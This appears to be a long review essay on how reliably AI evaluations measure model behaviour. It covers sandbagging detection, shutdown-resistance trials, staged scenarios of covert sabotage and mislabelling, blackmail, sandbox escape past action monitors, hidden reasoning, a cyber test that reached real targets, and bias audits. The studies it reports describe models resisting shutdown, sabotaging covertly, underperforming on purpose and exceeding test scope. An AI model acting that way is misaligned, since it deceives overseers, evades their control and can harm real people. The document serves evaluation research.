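Changing the prompt was no more helpful. The blue team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and expected sandbaggers to improve more than honest models. But many prompts raised honest models' scores by as much or more, and different honest models responded to different prompts. Prompt wording changes scores a lot in general, so a higher score after a new prompt is weak evidence that a model is hiding an ability.

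In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct demonstration of a task, written by a stronger model, and looked for a large improvement. One sandbagger's scores rose sharply across several tasks, by roughly as much as it had been hiding. The team identified this model and cleared one of the honest ones, but lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so it finished with two of the five right.

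The team had run out of time to train the second sandbagger on the hacking exercises where it was underperforming. When the researchers did this training after the game, its score rose by about 35 points, so one demonstration was enough to restore the performance of both sandbaggers. But the researchers had built the model and knew it was hiding only about 13 points. The rest of the increase must have come from something else, such as ordinary learning. A tester who treated the whole increase as hidden ability would have overestimated that ability almost threefold.

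Honest models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, but the test created that jump, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying the demonstration.

The researchers also tried noise injection after the game, but the effect was much weaker than in the earlier experiments. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well. Models trained to sandbag may be harder to disrupt than models instructed to do so.

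These results come from one blue team and too few models to estimate any method's success rate. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The sandbaggers had also learned to underperform without needing to reason about it. A model that had to plan its underperformance might reveal the plan in its reasoning, or it might adapt to the tests and be harder to catch.

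### Confessions and internal signs

Asking a model whether it hides an ability can produce false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several ordinary models, such as whether they deliberately underperformed on certain evaluations. Llama 3.1 8B falsely said yes to six of them and Llama 3.3 70B to three, while Gemma 3 27B and two OpenAI models made no false confessions. The Llama models may have said yes because they tend to agree, in which case they would probably confess again on a retest.

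Internal measurements may be more useful. In the auditing game, a deception probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) correctly flagged one of the two sandbaggers. The blue team didn't trust the probe enough to act on it, partly because similar probes also flagged honest models.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 20 billion to 70 billion parameters the same 400 questions, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an instruction that encouraged wrong answers. They then grouped the attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different places in the text, by which ones tended to vary together. In all four models, and with each of four grouping methods, connections within the groups were sparser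 when the instruction encouraged wrong answers.

Niyigaba and colleagues also checked whether any change of wording would have the same effect. Rewording the honest instruction changed the connections by at most 0.24 percentage points, while the drops under sandbagging ranged from 0.31 to 1.66. Sandbagging therefore had a larger effect than rewording, though in some cases the margin was narrow.

Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered some of the suppressed performance in every model, and more than switching off random heads did on average. It lowered scores under the honest instruction by no more than 1.25 points. That makes general damage or improvement an unlikely explanation. But the researchers chose the heads by comparing a condition they knew was honest with one they knew was not. Someone testing a model for hidden abilities doesn't know whether it is being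 honest in either condition.

### What does a jump in scores show?

A jump in a model's score doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. The model may only have learned the answer format or, as in tic-tac-toe, copied the demonstration.

How strongly a jump in score suggests sandbagging also depends on how many models are honest. Suppose 5 of every 100 models sandbag, and training on a single demonstration produces a large jump in all 5 of them and in 20% of the honest ones. Then 5 sandbaggers and 19 honest models will jump, so a model that jumps has only a 21% chance of being a sandbagger. Repeating the training with other seeds would show whether the jump was luck, but it wouldn't separate sandbaggers from honest models that really improve from the demonstration, because those models will improve each time too.

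A stable if-then profile would be better evidence of concealment, provided the score depends on something unrelated to the task's difficulty. Mistral Large is a good example. The arithmetic was the same under both notes and only the consequence of doing well differed, so difficulty can't explain the gap in scores. That consequence resembles the external incentive that clinicians look for. The gap still doesn't establish the motive, because a model might want to be deployed or might have read the note as a hint that its developers preferred a low score.

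A tester who wants to find out how dangerous a model could be may not need to know why it scored low, because the higher score is the relevant one whether the model was hiding its ability or just confused. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on correct examples of the task to remove any sandbagging, since they found this easier than detecting it. Detection still matters because a model that concealed one ability might conceal others, including on tasks for which nobody can write good examples.

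### Consistently low scores

A model that hides an ability well will score low every time, so test-retest reliability may be excellent. If the model performs properly only when the prompt has a feature found in one in 10,000 prompts, a tester who tries 100 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including that feature.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a more general version of this point. If a model can exactly reproduce the behavior of a weaker one, no evaluator who looks only at behavior can tell them apart. An evaluator can detect an imperfect imitation only by testing an input on which the two models respond differently, and only if the evaluator can notice the difference. Testing a wider range of inputs therefore gives the evaluator more chances to detect the imitation than repeating the same ones.

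The proof doesn't cover methods that change or inspect the model, so failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of inability than failure on another rerun. If a model still fails a task after training on good demonstrations, and comparable models improve with the same training, it probably lacks the ability. Some doubt remains, because a habit that a model developed by itself may be harder to undo.

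## When a model misbehaves in a staged scenario, does the behaviour belong to the model?

A staged scenario is a fictional situation, typically a job with files, messages and tools, in which a model can do something its developers wouldn't want. Researchers build scenarios to look for tendencies that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in ordinary use. A model may misbehave every time they run one, but each run repeats the same wording, pressure and hints that it is a test, so the consistency could come from the scenario rather than the model. The most thoroughly tested example of such misbehaviour is resistance to being shut down.

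### A shutdown notice in a math test

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The researchers, who work at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, had each model solve a series of simple math problems, running a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a notice warned the model that running the command again would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model got around the shutdown and answered more problems.

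In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) summarises results in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding a line to the user's message telling the model to comply with a shutdown cut the rate to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the message made clear that this applied even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over every other instruction.

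The position of the instruction mattered too. Models were consistently less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before the conversation) than when it was in the user's message. This surprised Schlatter and colleagues, because developers generally want the system prompt to carry more weight. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, models resisted at rates of up to 97% (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%). That interval accounts only for chance variation, and moving or rewriting one sentence can change the rate by far more than two percentage points.

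### Two explanations for the same result

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind built their own version of the experiment and read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning. They ran each version of the prompt 1,000 times:

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown before the notice | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
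| Clear statement that shutdown outranks the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after Gemini had finished the problems | 100% |

If self-preservation had caused the behavior, it should have appeared in the last two versions, where the threat was greater or the task was already over. The clarified instructions also removed the behavior in o3 and o4-mini, which complied in all 500 runs of each version. The DeepMind team concluded that the models had tried to do what they took to be their main job, because nobody had told them clearly which instruction took priority. Gemini also often described the scenario as a possible puzzle. In 89% of the non-compliant runs with an advance warning, it raised the possibility that dealing with the shutdown notice was the real challenge.

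The two teams disagree partly because they scored the behaviour differently. DeepMind counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, even a quick look at the files. Palisade counted only successful resistance, and in its early tests Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time it was told to allow the shutdown.

Palisade replied that some of the models it tested still resisted shutdown even when told that shutdown took priority over everything else. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than the prompts the team had written, so two instructions that both seem clear to a person can have different effects. Palisade also said it had never claimed to have found a survival instinct. It thinks the models resist largely because of something like a drive to complete tasks.

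Both teams therefore accept that the behavior recurs under the same prompt. They dispute how much of it comes from unclear instructions and how much from a drive that can override clear ones. The answer may differ between models. Ambiguity explains GPT-5's resistance well, since one sentence was enough to stop it, but explains Grok 4's poorly, since that model still resisted in two thirds of trials after the prompt had dealt with the unfinished task.

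A conflict with the task doesn't explain every result of this kind either. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, most models still blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared the company's aims. Anthropic couldn't say how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion that the situation was staged.

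### Is it reassuring if the model only wants to finish?

People who worry about AI risk have long predicted that machines would resist shutdown even without any wish to live. The argument, called instrumental convergence, is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so most systems with goals have a reason to avoid being switched off. On this view, a model that resists shutdown to finish math problems is behaving as predicted, and clearer instructions are only a partial fix, because a user can forbid interference with a shutdown script but can't list every other harmful shortcut in advance.

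The other side replies that the source of the goal matters. If a goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also limit it, and a developer can tell the model that those limits come first. A goal acquired in training would persist across conversations and might survive such instructions. The DeepMind team accepts that its fix may fail elsewhere and that unclear instructions could cause serious accidents. It denies only that this experiment is good evidence of a model pursuing its own goals.

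Thorstad adds that a system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, so survival being useful for one of them doesn't determine what the system will do. Thorstad also objects to drawing large conclusions from a single task in which little was at stake, and notes that the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came largely from one of the thirteen models. These objections are fair as criticism of predictions about catastrophe, but they are less relevant to someone deciding whether to use Grok 4 as an agent.

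*ShutdownMod* (2026) studies the question outside the math test by adding shutdown requests to existing records of agents at work, using three software engineering datasets and seven models. It too tests only goals that the prompt supplies. It also can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to request a shutdown, because that agent would score as fully compliant.

In the terms used for finks and mimics, the shutdown experiments revealed a disposition, but a narrower one than the headlines suggested. Some models tend to finish assigned work when their instructions don't clearly put something else first. They had that tendency before the test, and an ordinary user could run into it. The 97% figure doesn't establish a general will to survive, because it was measured during an unfinished math test and the tendency to finish assigned work could explain it.

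### Covert sabotage in eleven runs out of twenty

Anthropic's newer scenarios are longer and more elaborate. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in fictional jobs and looked for serious misconduct. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment on another model because of welfare concerns, but its manager has overruled it and the experiment is about to run.

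The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. An auditing model played the colleagues and simulated the computer system, so the runs followed a fixed description but weren't identical. A GPT-5.5 judge then classified each transcript. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorization in 19 of its 20 runs. It concealed what it had done in 11 of those and told the team in the other 8. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the remaining ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs.

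Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered and admitted it in 13 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, and GPT-5.5 in 7. Many models evidently treated the welfare concern as a reason to act, but nearly all left the team able to object.

Lynch and colleagues consider 20 runs enough to show that a behavior recurs in a model but too few to rank models by rate. They worry more about how they found the scenario, because they searched for situations that produced interesting failures and repeatedly revised this one against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model may have a low rate only because nobody found the version of the scenario that triggers the behavior in it.

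### Why more runs can't correct the search

Searching for a striking result can mislead in two ways, and repetition corrects only one of them. Suppose a researcher writes 100 versions of a scenario and runs each five times, and the model's true rate of misbehavior is 10% under every version. There is a 58% chance that at least one version will show misbehavior in three or more of its five runs. If the researcher picks that version and runs it another 1,000 times with new seeds, the rate will fall back to about 10%, showing that the first result was luck.

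Now suppose the model misbehaves 90% of the time under one of the 100 versions and never under the other 99. Repeating that one version 1,000 times will give about 90% again, which is correct for that version, but the average across all 100 is 0.9%. More reruns won't bring the result closer to 0.9%, because each one includes the details that led the researcher to choose the scenario. The rate in ordinary use isn't 0.9% either, unless users encounter the 100 versions equally often.

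The researchers tuned the sabotage scenario against both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they are the fairest pair to compare. Opus 4.5 intervened in 8 runs and disclosed it every time, so tuning alone doesn't account for Gemini's secrecy. In another scenario, about a company founder hiding a suspicious payment, the researchers tuned mostly against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Opus 4.5 in only 2. A high rate in a model that played little part in the tuning is fairly good evidence about that model.

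Low rates are harder to interpret. In a scenario about leaking confidential safety results, Opus 4.5 leaked nothing in 20 runs of the final version, but earlier versions with a more active human intermediary had produced higher leak rates. The model would have looked worse if the researchers had stopped revising at one of those versions.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends partly on how hard researchers searched for the behavior. A member of the Palisade team has argued that readers are right to be skeptical of a single alarming result if they don't know how much searching it took to find. Palisade found shutdown resistance in roughly the second thing it tried, so the behavior is unlikely to be limited to a narrow set of unusual prompts.

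A heavily tuned scenario can still be useful. If a safety team wants to know whether a model will ever deceive its operators when it objects to their work, one convincing case is enough, provided that something like the scenario could happen in real use. But it would be a mistake to quote 11 in 20 as the rate at which Gemini deceives people at work.

### Changing one sentence

Lynch and colleagues also ran an experiment that depends less on how they found the scenario. They asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, they told the models that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When they instead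 said that developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this training, the error rate fell to 3.3%.

The transcripts and the correct answers were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. The choice of transcripts still limits the conclusion, because they all concerned AI welfare or mass surveillance, subjects on which Claude models often take a moral position. Other companies' models may have had much lower error rates only because the transcripts didn't involve anything those models tend to protect.

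The direction of the effect is much better established than any single percentage, because the absolute rates also depended on details unrelated to the models' values. With a tighter limit on output length, Opus 4.8 appeared to mislabel only 50.0% of the time, because the limit cut off some answers before they reached the label. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Claude Mythos Preview's errors from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, usually because it refused to give one.

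### When a rewording removes the behavior

Less dramatic scenarios have the same problem. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave agents a set of files and almost no instructions, using prompts such as "Do what you want." The study counted several kinds of behavior, including boundary probing, in which an agent tests the limits of its environment. Most of the probing was reasoning about software the agent wasn't allowed to load, with few attempts to escape.

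In a pilot with two small models and 80 runs, the researchers replaced these prompts with sentences that meant the same thing, such as "It is entirely up to you what you do." One model's probing fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1.

We have no more reason to treat the new prompts as neutral than the original, so we can't conclude that the original created the probing and the new ones revealed the model's true character. When the researchers gave the agents a city government's budgeting files, the same kind of rewording raised Llama 3.1 8B's probing from 0.13 turns per run to between 0.6 and 1.0.

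Broader descriptions were more consistent. Across four sets of files and four rewordings, the files that Llama wrote were always boilerplate, while the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, never wrote any. But how often they wrote anything varied widely. In one setting, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, none under one rewording and all under another.

Kozachek and Srivastava also reran one prompt on ten models with the same 15 seeds, although two of the models had changed version or provider by then. The original and new rankings of models by how often they produced something had a correlation of 0.85, and nine of the ten models kept their most frequent outcome. But Llama's rate of producing something rose from 53% to 100% without any rewording. Its rise after the prompt was reworded, from 53% to between 80% and 100%, was no larger, so the wording may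 not have caused it. The collapse in probing was proportionally larger, but it happened in an environment the rerun didn't cover.

### What chimpanzees have to do with it

Some critics think the whole line of research rests on weak methods. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Several researchers thought they were close to conversing with another species.

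Excitement about apes learning sign language ended after Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had shared it, recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and was mostly a repeated demand for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues liken this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing. Hans could have answered correctly a hundred times in a row with his trainer beside him, and the repetition would have made the evidence look stronger without removing the cue.

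Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find similar faults in research on scheming: it relies on anecdotes, lacks proper control conditions, doesn't say clearly what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms of human motives. They give the example of a study that told a model that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. If the model disabled its oversight, it may only have been following instructions. They accept that training could in theory produce scheming, and they call for stricter methods because the risk is serious.

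It is harder to accuse the newer studies of relying on anecdotes. Schlatter and colleagues ran over 100,000 trials, and Lynch and colleagues published rates with confidence intervals as well as striking transcripts. But running more trials doesn't rule out the possibility that cues in the prompt cause the behavior. If a prompt makes a shutdown notice look like part of a puzzle, every trial contains that hint. DeepMind used control conditions to test for this problem, and the behavior disappeared in the three models it tested.

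A defender can also say that a model's motives don't matter much if its behavior is dangerous. An agent that disables its own shutdown is a problem whether it is scheming, confused or too eager to finish. The comparison with Hans is also imperfect, because people will rely on agents in a way that nobody relied on Hans, and their prompts will contain the same kind of unintended cues. A model that responds to such a cue in the laboratory may also respond to it in an office. This is a good reason to fix the behavior, but it doesn't justify calling it scheming, which is the claim that Summerfield and colleagues dispute.

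### Consistency in being tested

Every staged scenario may also cue the model by looking staged. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and recognizes one on every run, its results will agree perfectly but reveal little about how it acts outside tests. Changing the scenario won't help if the new one also looks staged.

Models now very often recognise that they may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An obvious check is to compare runs where a model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't, but at that rate only about four runs in 100 would be free of suspicion. If the model behaved well in all four, the 95% interval for its rate of misbehaviour in such runs would still be 0% to 49%.

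A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic tried to measure whether such suspicion affected Mythos 5.2's actions by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely indicates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to adjust the audit's results.

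Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of evaluation awareness, its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The 0% had been perfectly repeatable, but it apparently depended in part on the model recognizing the test. Altering a model's internal activity might have other side effects, so the 7% isn't necessarily its rate in real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning about the shutdown notice suggests the opposite effect, since a model that suspects a puzzle may break a rule to solve it.

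In the sabotage scenario, there is too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour belongs to the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it suspected a test in 12 of 20 runs. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't voice suspicion. Lynch and colleagues find it striking that the only model to sabotage covertly more than once was also the one that most often suspected a test, but they can't tell whether one caused the other.

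A suspicion that the model didn't write down may also have influenced those eight runs. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes reports that a Mythos model acted on its awareness of a test without any trace of that awareness in its written reasoning. The institute's December tests suggest that written reasoning will become a poorer guide to such suspicions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

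In the same tests, the escape rate depends heavily on whether refusals are counted. The researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the version with the weakest protections, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in only about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure measures the model's ability to escape undetected, while its refusals are closer to evidence of its disposition.

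*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and separately whether they can distinguish such simulations from real use. In a later round of this work, UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advises caution about these figures because models increasingly recognize evaluations. Opus 4.7 may have scored zero because it was less inclined to continue the sabotage or because it was better at recognizing the test.

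### When the targets were real

In the summer of 2026, a test at the institute accidentally provided evidence from outside a simulation. Researchers had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately given it internet access and disabled the safeguards that general-release models carry. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations.

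*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. As in the original incident, the model often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

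This weakens a common excuse for misbehavior in staged scenarios, that the model knew nobody would get hurt. Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated, so its readiness to assume that a situation is fictional was part of the danger. The investigators recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, but good behavior from a model that suspects a test deserves less trust, because the model could behave worse when it decides that a situation is real.

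## Do bias audits measure the model or the audit?

A bias audit has an advantage over a staged scenario because the auditor can change one detail of a request, such as an applicant's name, and keep everything else the same. If the answers differ systematically, the name caused the difference. But the size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, also depends on the audit's format and materials. One audit can therefore give the same result on every rerun while another audit of the same model gives a different result.

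### One application, two names

The method comes from labor economics. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

With a language model, an auditor can submit exactly the same application under a White-sounding name and a Black-sounding name, in separate conversations, and compare the answers. Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap in callback rates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 24,024 such pairs. The model called back only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

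*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked how the names in its audit were perceived and found that perceived social class varied with the intended race. A name audit therefore measures the response to everything a name suggests, not only race.

### Thirty-six comparisons

Earlier audits of language models disagreed even about the direction of bias. Martin Lukk (2026) offered one explanation in a study of charitable aid, where models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 12 applications from each domain under 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated one application from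 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four applications.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's, in each domain and format. With that many tests, about two would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction, and the reversal didn't appear. Before correction, Black names were rated slightly higher, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, so a slight bias in their favor may be real.

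The order of the applications affected rankings about as much as the applicants' names did, and possibly more. Being listed first raised an application by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, though the difference between those two figures could be chance. Vohra and Ravikiran canceled the order effect by putting each race in each position equally often. If an auditor always listed the White applicant first, the models' preference for the first position would look like racial bias on every rerun.

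### What can a null result rule out?

An audit may find no bias because the models have none or because the audit can't detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran's simplest rankings couldn't detect bias. When the four applications differed only in the race suggested by the name, the models tied them every time. The models also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties on race aren't evidence that they recognized a bias test and behaved well. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a reasonable ranking for otherwise identical applications.

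The informative rankings therefore used applications of different quality. Each race appeared equally often at each quality level, so a racial effect would show up only over many rankings. The researchers also ran placebo bundles with the same design but with four names of the same race and gender, sorted into meaningless groups. Any gap between those groups is a false alarm, so the placebo shows how often the method finds bias where there is none.

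The placebos also exposed a problem with how the researchers measured evaluation awareness. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes for the request, they called 70% of the disguised racial comparisons tests of fairness, but also 74% of the placebos. When the researchers asked an open question instead, the models called only 2% of the disguised comparisons tests of fairness. The multiple-choice question had evidently produced most of the apparent awareness.

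To find out how small a bias the audit could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran planted known disparities in the triage rankings:

| Planted gap, in places | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit reliably detected a gap of 0.25 places but couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. It can't settle the dispute, because the largest ranking penalty in the charitable-aid study was only 0.067 places.

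An equivalence test deals with this directly, because the researcher sets a margin in advance and checks whether the data exclude a gap that large. Vohra and Ravikiran used a margin of 0.067 places. Their first 150 hiring bundles could exclude only penalties of more than 0.174 places, so they collected 600 more. Over all 750, the gap between Black and White names was 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027. The 90% interval, which this test uses, runs from about −0.036 to 0.052 and lies inside the margin. They decided to collect more data after seeing the first estimate, which weakens the result a little, but they disclosed this and kept the same margin.

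This makes the null result informative for hiring rankings. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps the rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so the audit would probably miss a penalty of 0.067 there. In all three domains, the ratings data excluded an advantage as large as the published one.

### Errors that survive a rerun

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a bias that they had created. They reworded the rating instructions for part of the hiring audit, and under one new wording, Black names scored 0.32 points lower than White names. A harmless change of wording seemed to have made the models discriminate.

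The two groups of names had appeared on different applications. To save requests, the researchers had paired each application with only some of the names, and their schedule happened to put Black names on the weaker applications more often. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names. When the researchers compared both groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01. A new schedule that treated the groups equally also gave a result close to zero. Rerunning the faulty schedule would have reproduced the false bias, because White names would again have appeared more often on the better applications.

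Morla and colleagues initially made a statistical mistake that could make an unbiased model look biased. They scored each application under six combinations of race and gender and took the difference between the highest and lowest scores. An early draft reported that this spread was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical reruns and interpreted that as substantial disparity. But six random numbers spread out more than two do, on average. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six draws and 1.13 for two, so a model with no bias would show a ratio of about 2.25. The researchers now compare the spread with the spread expected from six draws of the model's own noise.

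### Two hundred answers, one template or many

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how much a bias score depends on the prompt. They put 200 stereotype statements into 401 templates, which varied the wording, the task, the tone, the role assigned to the model and the perspective it was told to take. Eight models gave 641,600 responses in total.

One experiment separated the effect of wording from chance. At temperature zero, models changed their answer at least once in 10.5% of cases when given three equivalent wordings, and in 6.3% when given the same prompt three times. The difference of about 4 points is probably real, with a 95% interval of 1 to 7.5. But a researcher who had tested only the rewordings would have attributed all of the instability to wording, though more than half of it could have been noise.

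The type of task had a greater effect on comparisons between models. The researchers turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of test, each modeled on an existing bias benchmark. In 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models, the model that was less biased on one test was more biased on another. Some of these pairs had similar scores, but the evidence for a reversal was strong in five. Rewording the question within one kind of test mostly did not change the ranking.

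The tests may disagree partly because they count different things as bias. Some require the model to choose an option and count a stereotyped choice as bias. Gan and colleagues also asked for an explanation and had three of the eight audited models judge its stance. In 31.2% of responses, the choice counted as biased but the explanation didn't endorse the stereotype, while the reverse happened in 3.0%. A model may choose the stereotyped option because it has to choose something, just as models took sides on the Political Compass Test when testers gave them no alternative. The explanation isn't necessarily a better guide to the model's disposition, and it was harder for the judges to classify.

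Gan and colleagues then asked how best to use 200 responses per model. They took the average over 360 templates as the reference and simulated 10,000 audits of each design by sampling from the existing responses. An audit that used one template for all 200 statements missed the reference by 10.63 percentage points on average. Spreading the 200 responses at random over all the templates and statements cut the error to 1.86 points. It also cut the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20.6% to 4.8%.

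Generalizability theory predicts this when the interaction between model and wording is large. But the reference is only an average over the templates the researchers chose, so an error of 1.86 points describes how well a small audit predicts a large one. Neither audit's result is necessarily close to the bias users would encounter.

### Biases that keep their direction

Audits can detect real differences between models as well as their own artifacts. Gao and colleagues gave the same job postings, résumés and instructions to 14 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 points, a gap similar to those researchers have found among human employers. Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. The gender gap also reversed. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer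 models with results favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

Every model got the same audit, so the audit alone can't explain why GPT-3.5 leaned one way and the others leaned the opposite way or not at all. Gao and colleagues suggest that later safety training pushed models past neutrality. The evidence for a change between generations is weaker than it might seem from the number of résumés, because the older generation consists of one model.

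These gaps are compatible with Vohra and Ravikiran's null result. Both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favored Black names by 1.04 points in the first. The second combined the model's yes-or-no hiring decisions with those of four other models, so a 1-point gap in one of the five would move the combined figure by only 0.2 points, too little for that audit to detect.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether effects persist when the test materials change. Their software has a language model write two versions of each application that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's gender. For nine such features, they regenerated all the versions with three random seeds and gave them to Gemma 3 12B. Every effect kept the same sign across the seeds, and sizes typically varied by less than a point, though one measure of bias toward women was 2.0,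 2.0 and 0.2 points.

That result needs caution because all 27 estimates were positive, even for features such as basic office software skills. The model that wrote the applications might have made every "positive" version slightly more appealing. But in the main experiment, the software sometimes labeled the female version as positive and sometimes the male version, like a reverse-keyed item. GPT-4.1 favored women under both labelings, by 2.9 and 3.0 points.

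The biases also ran in the same direction across tasks. In hiring, loan approval and university admissions, all 22 gender biases that the software detected favored women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favored minority groups. In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4's response cited possible fraud when the applicant was "Caucasian" and a strong income when he was "African American". A single pair is weak evidence, but across 1,490 pairs the model approved minority applicants 6 percentage points more often.

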